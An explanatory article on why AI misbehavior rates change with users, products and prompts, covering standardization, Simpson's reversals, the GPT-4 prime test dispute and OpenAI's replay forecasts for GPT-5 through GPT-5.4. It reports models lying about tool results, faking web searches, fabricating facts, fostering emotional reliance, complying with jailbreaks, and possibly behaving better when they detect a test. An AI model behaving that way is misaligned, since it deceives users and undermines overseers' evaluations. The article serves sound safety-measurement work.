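# Why AI misbehavior rates change when users, products and prompts change

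## How a misbehavior rate can change when the model does not

A misbehavior rate is the number of flagged incidents divided by the amount the AI model was used, measured in a stated unit. An incident is anything the developer does not want the model to do, such as writing a harassing reply or falsely claiming to have searched the web. For chat assistants, the unit is often one reply by the model, called an assistant turn. Because incidents are rare, the rate is usually given per 100,000 turns. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used this measure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and had another model grade replies for 20 categories of misbehavior. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the grading model flagged disallowed sexual content 110.2 times per 100,000 turns and extremist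 content 4.6 times.

A misbehavior rate depends on both the model and what people ask of it. The crude rate is the unadjusted rate over all traffic. The traffic mix is the share of traffic that comes from each kind of user, task or product. A stratum is a slice of traffic within which use is roughly alike, such as all coding-agent sessions. A confounder is something that changes along with the model and also affects the misbehavior rate, so people easily mistake its effect for the model's.

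The count depends on the grader too, so a comparison between two models means little unless the same grader judged both with the same instructions. The rate also depends on the unit. Suppose a model working on a programming task takes 200 actions in response to one request, and one of them is an incident. The rate is either one incident per request or one per 200 actions, so a developer that switched from counting requests to counting actions would report a 200-fold improvement without any change in the model.

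### What moves around a fixed model

A snapshot is one fixed set of model weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer can leave a snapshot untouched for months while its users, the number of people trying to abuse it, the products it runs in, the amount of agent use and its system prompts all change.

New users bring new requests. An assistant first used by programmers may gain a few million schoolchildren, who ask about different topics and word their requests differently. A product surface is a place where people use the model, such as a chat app, a coding tool or an API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model), and each surface attracts different kinds of work. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, whereas a chatbot only replies. Williams and colleagues point out that one coding job can involve hundreds of tool calls,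 and every call that edits a file or sends a request over the network could cause kinds of harm that a chat reply can't.

The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. An operator can rewrite it quickly, which changes how the same weights answer the same question. Adversarial users try to get forbidden output, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request so that the model complies. These users may account for a large share of incidents even if there are very few of them.

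Williams and colleagues at OpenAI write that usage distributions change over time, and they list new applications, world events, third-party tools and the season of the year among the causes. They also compared how much each category's rate moved within a single deployment with how much it moved from one deployment to the next, when the model changed. The median movement was larger within a deployment. Movement between deployments was larger only among the categories with the biggest swings, those above the 75th percentile.

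That comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, so the system was not quite the same throughout each one, as the authors acknowledge. Chance must also account for some of the movement, because the authors compared weekly samples and many of the categories are rare. Even in a sample of 700,000 turns, a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 amounts to about 32 flagged replies, and chance can easily move that count five or six higher or lower. A single week's sample is noisier still. The result makes a bare before-and-after comparison of two crude rates hard to defend, but it does not establish that users' habits matter more than models do.

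The published rates also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers left out Temporary Chats, employees' own use, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex and every conversation with a file attached. If programmers moved their work from ChatGPT to Codex, any misbehavior there would no longer be counted, and the ChatGPT rate could fall without any model having improved.

### The crude rate as a weighted average

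Let $w_i$ be the share of traffic in stratum $i$ (the shares add up to 1) and $r_i$ the misbehavior rate within that stratum. The crude rate is then

$$R = \sum_i w_i \, r_i$$

or in words, multiply each stratum's share by its rate and add up the products. Most of the changes described above act on the shares. A new system prompt acts on the rates, even though the weights stay as they were. Adversarial users can do both, since more of them may arrive and the ones already there may find better jailbreaks.

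In an invented example, traffic has two strata, chat and agent use. Agent use is a tenth of the traffic under the old model, and has grown to four tenths by the time the new model has replaced it.

| | Old model: share | Old model: rate per 100,000 | New model: share | New model: rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 20 | 60% | 15 |
| Agent use | 10% | 400 | 40% | 300 |
| All traffic | 100% | 58 | 100% | 129 |

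The old crude rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 400 = 18 + 40 = 58. The new one is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 300 = 9 + 120 = 129. The new model's rate is 25% lower than the old model's in both chat and agent use, but somebody looking only at the bottom row would conclude that it misbehaves more than twice as often.

Without a new model, the old rates and the new shares would have given 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 400 = 172 incidents per 100,000 turns. The old snapshot's rate would have risen from 58 to 172, with its weights unchanged, because people gave it different work. The new model's rate of 129 is an improvement on that figure.

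A smaller shift than the one in the table could still raise the crude rate. With the new model's rates, the crude rate is 15 plus 285 times the agent share of traffic. It exceeds the old rate of 58 once the agent share rises from 10% to more than about 15.1%, even though the rate in each stratum has fallen by 25%. Agent sessions produce incidents at twenty times the rate of chat, so each percentage point of traffic that moves from chat to agents adds nearly three incidents per 100,000 turns.

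### Standardization

A standardized rate is the overall rate a model would have if its rate in each stratum were applied to a fixed traffic mix. With the old mix as the standard, the new model's rate is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 300 = 43.5, compared with 58 for the old model. Demographers have long used the same method to compare death rates, because a town with many pensioners can have a higher death rate than a younger town with worse doctors.

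An analyst could also use the new mix as the standard, which gives 129 against 172 incidents per 100,000 turns, a gap of 43 rather than the 14.5 found with the old mix. The ratio is 0.75 with either mix, but only because the rates in both strata fall by the same proportion in this example. When they change by different proportions, the ratio also depends on the mix, and if one rises while the other falls, the choice of mix can determine which model looks better. The analyst therefore has to justify the reference mix, preferably before seeing the results.

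How to average is a separate choice. The biostatisticians Keiding and Clayton, who have written on the history of standardization, trace a difference of approach in the field to the distinction between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios. Suppose the new model had halved the chat rate, from 20 to 10, and cut the agent rate by only a tenth, from 400 to 360. The standardized rate on the old mix would be 45, which is 22% below 58. Averaging the proportional changes instead, with the traffic shares as weights, gives a fall of 46%. Both calculations are correct, but the first depends mostly on agent sessions, where most of the incidents happen, and the second mostly on chat, where most of the turns happen. The first is more useful to a developer concerned with how many incidents occur, and someone told only that the model is "46% safer" would not learn that most of the remaining incidents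 are in agent sessions.

### Kitagawa's decomposition

Standardization removes the effect of the mix but doesn't measure how large it was. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to measure it. She wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from differences in their age, sex and race composition. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) restates her formula and shows that it is a special case of a regression method that economists use to study wage gaps.

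Her formula splits the change in the crude rate into two parts. The mix effect is the change in each stratum's share times the average of its old and new rates:

$$\text{mix effect} = \sum_i \frac{r_i^{\text{old}} + r_i^{\text{new}}}{2}\,\left(w_i^{\text{new}} - w_i^{\text{old}}\right)$$

The rate effect is the change in each stratum's rate times the average of its old and new shares:

$$\text{rate effect} = \sum_i \frac{w_i^{\text{old}} + w_i^{\text{new}}}{2}\,\left(r_i^{\text{new}} - r_i^{\text{old}}\right)$$

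In the example, chat's share fell by 0.3 and its average rate is 17.5, which contributes −5.25. The agents' share rose by 0.3 and their average rate is 350, which contributes +105. The mix effect is therefore +99.75. Chat's rate fell by 5 and its average share is 0.75, which contributes −3.75. The agents' rate fell by 100 and their average share is 0.25, which contributes −25. The rate effect is therefore −28.75. The two effects add up to +71, which is the change in the crude rate from 58 to 129.

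Using averages is a convention, and Kitagawa also had a three-component version that separates out the part of the change that arises because shares and rates changed together. With the old model as the baseline, the changed shares alone would have added 114, the changed rates alone would have removed 14.5, and the remaining −28.5 is the interaction. The interaction is negative here mostly because the agent rate fell while the agent share grew. The two-component formula splits the interaction equally between the two effects, which turns 114 into 99.75 and −14.5 into −28.75. Two analysts can therefore report different rate effects from identical data without either making a mistake, so they should name the version they used.

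Oaxaca and Sierminska note that the method needs only the shares and the rates, not individual records, which helps when the underlying data cannot be shared for privacy reasons. A developer could publish a table of four shares and four rates, and outsiders could repeat the calculation without reading any conversations.

The rate effect, however, includes everything that changed the rates within strata, and the model is only one possible cause. If the operator tightened the system prompt in the same week as the release, the rate effect also includes the result of that edit. It includes changes in the work within a stratum too. For example, agents that now run for hours instead of minutes still count as "agent use", so any extra incidents from the longer runs raise the agent rate.

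### Simpson's reversal

A Simpson's reversal occurs when a total moves in the opposite direction to every one of its strata, as in the chat-and-agent example. It is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described related effects around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a case from the Covid-19 pandemic. In early data, China had a higher death rate among confirmed cases in every age group, but Italy had a higher rate overall because its confirmed cases were older.

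This can happen only if two conditions hold. First, the traffic mix must differ between the two models, because with equal shares a fall in every stratum lowers the total. Second, the ranges of the stratum rates must overlap. A weighted average lies between its lowest and highest components, so if the new model's worst stratum had a lower rate than the old model's best one, no shift in traffic could reverse the comparison. In the example, the old rates run from 20 to 400 and the new ones from 15 to 300, so the ranges overlap widely.

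Full reversals seem uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables produced one, but adds that this figure is useful in practice only if real data resemble those tables. Data from a model release probably don't, because developers tend to launch products and models together. The products they have been adding are agents, so the mix of tasks shifts in one direction, toward work with more opportunities for error.

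People sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" for a milder problem, in which an average hides a bad result in one component. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small language models to show less gender bias and then tested them for bias on other attributes such as age, religion and physical appearance. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. But on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the text does not contain enough information, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* connects this to Simpson's paradox. However, the benchmark was half ambiguous and half unambiguous questions both before and after training, and with a fixed mix the average cannot rise if accuracy falls on both types. Overall accuracy on physical appearance rose because a large gain on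 the unambiguous questions outweighed the loss on the ambiguous ones. Looking at each type of question separately reveals the problem, as it does in Simpson's paradox, but standardization would not have helped here because the mix never changed.

### Whether to trust the total or the strata

The total often misleads where the strata do not, as in the invented example, but arithmetic does not guarantee this. The best-known argument for why not comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013) uses a table of 80 patients, half of whom took a drug. Overall, 50% of patients recovered with the drug and 40% without it. Among men, 60% recovered with the drug and 70% without it, and among women, 20% and 30%. The drug appears to help patients overall but to harm both men and women.

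In this example, the separate results for men and women give the right answer. Men recover more often than women with or without the drug, and they made up 30 of the 40 patients who took it but only 10 of the 40 who didn't. Sex is therefore a confounder, and comparing men with men and women with women removes its influence. Suppose the numbers were the same, but patients were grouped by blood pressure measured after treatment instead of by sex. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients within those groups leaves out part of its effect, and the combined results give its real effect. Because the tables are identical in both cases, choosing the right comparison requires knowledge about what causes what that the tables don't contain.

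Pearl's general test uses a diagram with arrows drawn from causes to effects. Any path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment carries a spurious association, which the analyst has to block by stratifying on a variable on that path. The analyst must not stratify on a consequence of the treatment.

A model release can be analyzed in the same way as the drug. If a company times the release to coincide with the launch of a coding tool it had already planned, the launch brings in agent traffic, which leads to more incidents. Agent share is then a confounder, and the stratum rates (or a standardized rate) are the fair basis for judging the model. But if no product launched with the model, and people began giving it long autonomous jobs because it could finish them and its predecessor couldn't, the changed mix is itself an effect of the release. The crude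 rise from 58 to 129 then correctly measures how the release changed the number of incidents per 100,000 turns, even though the new model behaves better at any given kind of task.

Pearl also states a theorem that explains why reversals feel impossible. An action that makes an event more likely in every subpopulation must make it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes. Taking a drug does not change a patient's sex, so nobody thinks to mention this condition in the drug example. A model release may well violate it, since a more capable model changes what people use it for. Both explanations above can also be partly true, with a tool launch and a more capable model each drawing in agent work. In that case, neither the overall rate nor the separate chat and agent rates isolate the effect of the release, and the analyst needs further data,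 such as which customers received the coding tool and when.

Splitting the data more finely can reverse a comparison again. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades, then lower grades once the analyst compares students of the same age, then higher grades again once the analyst also accounts for parents' income. The same can happen in the invented example. Suppose the old model's agent traffic was half short sessions, at 100 incidents per 100,000 turns, and half long sessions, at 700. That averages 400, as in the table. Suppose the new model's agent traffic was three quarters short sessions, at 110, and one quarter long sessions, at 870. That averages 300. The agent rate fell by a quarter even though the rate rose in both short and long sessions. Analysts therefore need a reason for choosing one set of strata over another.

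Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that some instances of the paradox do not come from confounding, so Pearl's framework cannot fully capture it. This objection matters less for misbehavior rates than it might elsewhere. Kitagawa's formula can describe how the total changed without any causal theory, but deciding whether the model caused the change requires a causal claim.

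### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

An early public dispute about a changing model centered on the mix of questions in a test. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One of its tests gave each snapshot 500 questions, each asking whether a given number was prime, and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The June GPT-4 had also stopped showing its work, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four.

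The press took this as a collapse. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…*, reported a fall from 98% to 2%, which rounds the figures fairly. But the headline was about ChatGPT, and the researchers had tested snapshots through the API rather than the app most readers knew.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so "yes" was always the correct answer. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they ran the snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so the last digit would not give the answer away. The March GPT-4 nearly always answered that the number was prime. The June GPT-4 nearly always answered that it was composite, and the GPT-3.5 snapshots switched from composite to prime. Even in its long answers,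 the March GPT-4 typically listed the divisors to try and then declared the number prime without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were guessing and that the default guess had changed between March and June.

The formula for the crude rate applies here. Accuracy on the whole test is the share of primes times accuracy on primes, plus the share of composites times accuracy on composites. If the test contains only primes, the second term is zero. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on that test, 50% on an equal mix of primes and composites, and 0% on composites alone.

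The revised version of *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024, *Harvard Data Science Review*) used an even mixture of 500 primes and 500 composites. The researchers reported 84% accuracy for GPT-4's March snapshot and called the June snapshot poor. A model that gets 2.4% of primes and almost every composite right would score about 51% on this mixture, about the same as guessing.

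The 84% is hard to reconcile with the claim that the March snapshot merely guessed "prime". If it still got about 98% of the primes right, it must have got roughly 70% of the composites right. The mix of numbers is again the likely explanation. The revised study drew its composites evenly from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even and so easy for a model to reject. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed all the easy ones. The March snapshot therefore probably recognized easy composites and guessed on hard ones, while the June snapshot answered "composite" to nearly everything. Accuracy did get worse for anyone using that prompt, but it fell from 84% to about half, not from 98% to 2%, and the fall is no evidence that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a model can do under some prompt, from behavior, which is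 what it does under the prompt it receives, and a misbehavior rate measures only the second.

In the same study, the grading rule made GPT-4 appear to get worse at programming. The share of its answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June snapshot wrapped its code in formatting marks that the automatic judge could not process. With the marks removed in the revised study, GPT-4's score rose from about 50% in March to 70% in June.

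Chen and his co-authors also asked the models 100 questions that they should refuse, once in plain words and once inside a popular jailbreak. GPT-4 answered 21% of the plain questions in March and 5% in June. With the jailbreak, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. Both rates fell so much that only an extreme shift in traffic toward the jailbreak could have hidden the drop. If nobody had used the jailbreak in March, GPT-4's overall rate of answering forbidden questions would have risen by June only if more than about 62% of those questions had used the jailbreak in June.

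## GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT: replaying the same conversations through different models

Researchers chose the test questions in the GPT-4 dispute, but they don't choose what people ask in ordinary use, so comparing two models' records also means comparing two sets of conversations. OpenAI's researchers have tried to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the conversations by taking conversations people had with one model and having another model answer them.

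### Four models' records

Williams and colleagues sampled about 200,000 conversations from each of three deployments: GPT-5 (August 7 to November 11, 2025), GPT-5.1 (November 12 to December 9) and GPT-5.2 (December 11 to January 31, 2026). They sampled about 700,000 more from GPT-5.4 (March 12 to 26). All four are the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. The sample also excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in every conversation, so a change of grader cannot explain the differences between the models.

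These are the rates per 100,000 turns for nine categories of forbidden content:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
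| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Only three of the nine categories moved in one direction throughout. Graphic violence rose, while self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing (helping with a non-violent crime) fell. The other six rose at some points and fell at others. Sexual content, for example, fell with GPT-5.1 and then rose twice, ending 59% above where it started.

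Some of this variation is chance. In a sample of 200,000, the rates of 69.4 and 53.0 for sexual content amount to about 139 and 106 flagged replies, a difference of about two standard errors. The rise to 88.7 that followed is about four standard errors, which is much harder to explain by chance. GPT-5.1's extremism rate of 2.0 comes from about four flagged replies.

In the median category, misbehavior rates drifted more during each model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Because of this drift, the researchers now think it might have been better to replay conversations from only the most recent weeks, rather than from a long stretch of past traffic.

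### How a replay works

A replay gives recorded conversations to another model and generates its next response. OpenAI's name for it is deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
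2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions and count the incidents in each category. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade the new model's real traffic with the same instructions and compare.

For a new model X and an old model Y, $r(X \to Y)$ is the misbehavior rate when X answers prefixes from Y's deployment. For example, $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is the rate for GPT-5.4 on prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations. The rate in X's real traffic is written $r(X)$.

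Replaying conversations is a form of standardization that uses the old model's traffic as the reference mix. The analyst doesn't have to choose strata, because both models answer identical conversation prefixes.

Real prefixes also make a replay hard to recognize as a test, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real traffic as evaluation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's plain-language account of the study, gives a figure of 5.1% for replayed traffic. For conventional test suites, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, often because of clues such as exam-style questions.

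### Splitting a change into three ratios

Suppose Y's rate was $r(Y)$ and, after the release, X's rate is $r(X)$. Replaying each model on its own conversations as well gives enough rates to write the change as a product:

$$\frac{r(X)}{r(Y)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(Y \to Y)}}_{\text{model}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X \to Y)}}_{\text{prefix shift}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(X)\,/\,r(X \to X)}{r(Y)\,/\,r(Y \to Y)}}_{\text{environment mismatch}}$$

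The first ratio compares the two models on identical prefixes. The second keeps the new model and changes the prefixes from the old model's conversations to its own. The third compares how far the replay setup departs from the real product for each model, so it is 1 if the setup distorts both models' rates by the same factor, even a large one. If X's real rate is twice its replayed rate on the same conversations, the difference must come from something in the setup, such as a search tool that works differently, because the weights and prefixes are the same.

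Williams and colleagues use parts of this product to study their forecasting errors. Their results also allow the whole calculation for the nine categories above, if we assume that the simulated rates they list for the old model come from replaying its own conversations. They list these rates beside the forecasts for the new model without stating which conversations the old model answered. But they did run GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on those models' own conversations, and the listed rates are mostly close to the models' rates in real use (for GPT-5.2 and violent wrongdoing, 26.2 simulated against 24.9 real). The table below therefore uses this assumption.

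| | Realized change | Model | Prefix shift | Environment mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Hate, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 3.33 | 1.66 | 1.88 | 1.07 |
| Harassment, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 0.89 | 1.77 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.65 | 0.94 |

The change of model accounts for nearly all of the fall in violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.1 helped with violent crimes 45% less often than GPT-5 on the same conversations, and the actual rate in ChatGPT fell by 44%. The change of model and the change in prefixes each account for about half of the rise in hateful content.

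Harassment more than doubled when GPT-5.1 arrived, and the replay leaves most of the increase unexplained. GPT-5.1 had a rate of 34.2 when it answered its own users' prefixes again in the replay, compared with 70.4 in the real product. Something in ChatGPT that the replay did not reproduce caused that gap, but it can't be identified from these numbers.

Sexual content is the most interesting of the four because its rate in use rose even though the model improved on two fixed sets of prompts. The real rate rose by two thirds, from 53.0 to 88.7, but on GPT-5.1's conversations, GPT-5.2 produced a third less sexual content than GPT-5.1 did. In OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, which uses a fixed set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, the share of unsafe replies to the sexual prompts also fell, from 6.6% to 3.9%. This looks like a real case of what the invented chat-and-agent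 example described.

Users may not be solely responsible for the shift in prefixes, because a prefix contains the model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. If GPT-5.2 was more willing to begin a romantic story, its users' later messages would build on that story, and its prefixes would contain more scenes about to turn explicit. The model would then have caused part of the shift. The sampling periods also differ, since only GPT-5.2's includes the winter holidays. And if the researchers changed their replay setup between the two GPT-5.2 runs, some of the 2.65 reflects that change. The calculation supports a narrower conclusion, that GPT-5.2 was not worse than GPT-5.1 at answering the conversations GPT-5.1 had been getting.

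### Three forecasts for GPT-5.4

For the categories outside those nine, Williams and colleagues print no simulated rate for GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, so the full product is out of reach. A cruder split is still possible, into the step from the previous model's real rate to the forecast and the step from the forecast to the new model's real rate. Three categories, all of which roughly tripled or came close to it, give very different pictures:

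| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast ÷ previous | Real ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.05 | 1.04 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 0.84 | 3.03 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.15 | 20.7 |

Lying about tools means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. The rate in the real product was 65.0 with GPT-5.2. The replay used only conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2 and forecast a rate of 198.2 for the new model, close to the real rate of 206.8. This makes the new model, including any system prompt and tools that came with it, the most likely cause of the increase. That conclusion could be wrong if faulty tools in the replay provoked invented results, or if large errors in opposite directions cancelled out, a possibility the paper acknowledges. But either explanation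 would require a coincidence for the forecast to be so close to the real rate.

Emotional reliance covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the assistant. The replay forecast a slight fall, but the real rate was three times the forecast. The error could come from new prefixes, perhaps written by lonelier or more attached users, or from a faulty replay. Only $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$, the rate when GPT-5.4 is replayed on its own conversations, can separate the two. Williams and colleagues ran this replay and attribute most of their largest errors to the replay environment, but they do not discuss emotional reliance separately.

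They calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest error left in any GPT-5.4 category would have been about 2.5-fold. Changed prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the 3.03-fold error, and the environment must account for at least the remaining factor of 1.2. Because the environment might account for all of the error, this category gives no good evidence that GPT-5.4's users had changed.

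In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted that the rate would fall by about 85%, but it tripled. By the same bound, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error, and Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to the environment. They suspect that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a fault they say they have since fixed. The error is perhaps unsurprising, since the behavior involves the browser tool and the replay did not fully reproduce the product.

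A developer looking only at the real rates would have seen three similar increases. The change of model probably caused one of them. The other two remain unexplained because replaying conversations did not work well enough in those categories to identify the cause.

### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues preregistered their predictions and scoring rules for the GPT-5.4 study before seeing the results. They predicted that the replay's forecasts would be more accurate than both the previous model's real rate and an estimate from Challenging Prompts, which they converted into real-world rates using the record of earlier models. They also predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would appear above a rate of about 3 per 100,000.

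The replay was best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Three releases and nine categories gave 27 changes to predict, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the right direction for 12 of those 13, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. It missed the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, where it may have been right about the model and wrong only about the total rate.

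The gap between the two methods is a little less impressive than it looks, because three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where every model had scored zero and the test therefore predicted no change. In the ten cases where Challenging Prompts did predict a direction, it was right seven times and the replay was right nine times. On the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, which is little better than chance, so developers can learn very little from a small predicted rise or fall.

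Forecasting the size of the rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large as the median. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would also score well.

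Assuming that rates would not change worked about as well as the replay. The replay came closer than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study does not support the first prediction (p = 0.66, where a small p would have favored the replay). The paper points out that the replay came closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold. But those categories were selected for that change, so a forecast of "no change" had to be off by at least 1.5-fold in every one. The replay came closer in 3 of the other 9, and nobody knows before a release which group a category will fall into.

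The average also depends heavily on a few common categories. The scoring rule measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct, and it penalizes misses more in common categories. The replay's worst loss was in fabricated facts, where the model states something that its own reasoning treats as untrue. The replay forecast a rate of 127.2, but the previous rate was 267.7 and the real rate was 322.3. The replay would have come out ahead on average without that category, but much further behind without the category where it did best, lying about tools.

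The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Later they found two mistakes, both of which had made the replay look better by comparison. A calculation error had worsened the Challenging Prompts estimates, and someone had copied the previous rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

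To their credit, Williams and colleagues report the scores at each stage. The replay beat Challenging Prompts in 7 of 9 categories with the March forecasts (p = 0.13), 8 of 9 with the April forecasts (p = 0.006) and 6 of 9 after the corrections (p = 0.047). They write that the last result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either rival.

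The third prediction held, assuming the audit notices any behavior that occurs at least ten times in its sample. The audit covered about 700,000 real replies and found no new kind of misbehavior. In a sample that size, a behavior at the threshold rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average, and almost never fewer than ten times. Only one case supports the assumption that the audit is this sensitive. Run in retrospect on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, it would have found calculator hacking before release, but calculator hacking was fairly common, so this doesn't show that the audit would catch rarer behaviors.

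### What a replay leaves out

A replay generates one reply and stops. If a new model's first answer is harmless but tends to draw the user into an argument that ends in abuse four turns later, the replay misses the abuse. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That is reassuring for the average category, but longer tests would be most useful for the categories most likely to build up over a conversation, such as emotional reliance.

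The old model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix. If those replies agreed to a request that the new model would have refused at the start, the new model may continue to comply. A more permissive new model can also be given a conversation that the more cautious old model had already steered somewhere safe. The first ratio in the product therefore measures the model's effect on one reply, while any effect it has on where conversations go is counted in the prefix shift.

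Users in a replay also can't adapt to the new model by bringing it different work or probing its particular weaknesses. Requests that depend on new features are missing too, since prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations can't include requests to use a tool that arrived with its successor. The researchers warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capabilities. All four models in the study were versions of the same assistant, released within about seven months.

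The same caution applies to the finding that environment errors outweigh prefix errors, which concerns GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.2, if the reading of the simulated rates given above is right, violent wrongdoing had a forecast of 6.2 on GPT-5.1's conversations and a rate of 26.2 on GPT-5.2's own. That is a more than fourfold prefix shift, and better replay software would not have removed the resulting error. The factor is rough because the forecast must rest on few flagged replies, but it is well above 2.5.

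OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a replay of one million. OpenAI suggests oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which could help measure rare failures on familiar kinds of prompts.

### WildChat as a public substitute

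Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To find out what an outsider could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the anonymized transcripts. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

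The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private traffic. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance (p = 0.0025), but a developer or regulator would not want to base a decision on it. Still, the estimates for most categories were within a factor of three of the real rates, even though the conversations were two or three years old and came from much weaker models. Rates evidently differ enough between kinds of misbehavior that the differences remain visible after a big change in traffic mix.

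Outsiders also can't see the model's full reasoning, which several of OpenAI's categories depend on. The average error in those categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold without that reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

WildChat's age matters less for comparing models than for forecasting a rate. Anyone can use a fixed public set of conversations as a reference mix, so two companies' models could answer the same prefixes under the same grader. Neither company's private traffic allows that. The paper cautions that WildChat was tested only for chat and may suit OpenAI's models better than others because its conversations come from earlier ChatGPT models.

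### GPT-5.6: one simulation against another

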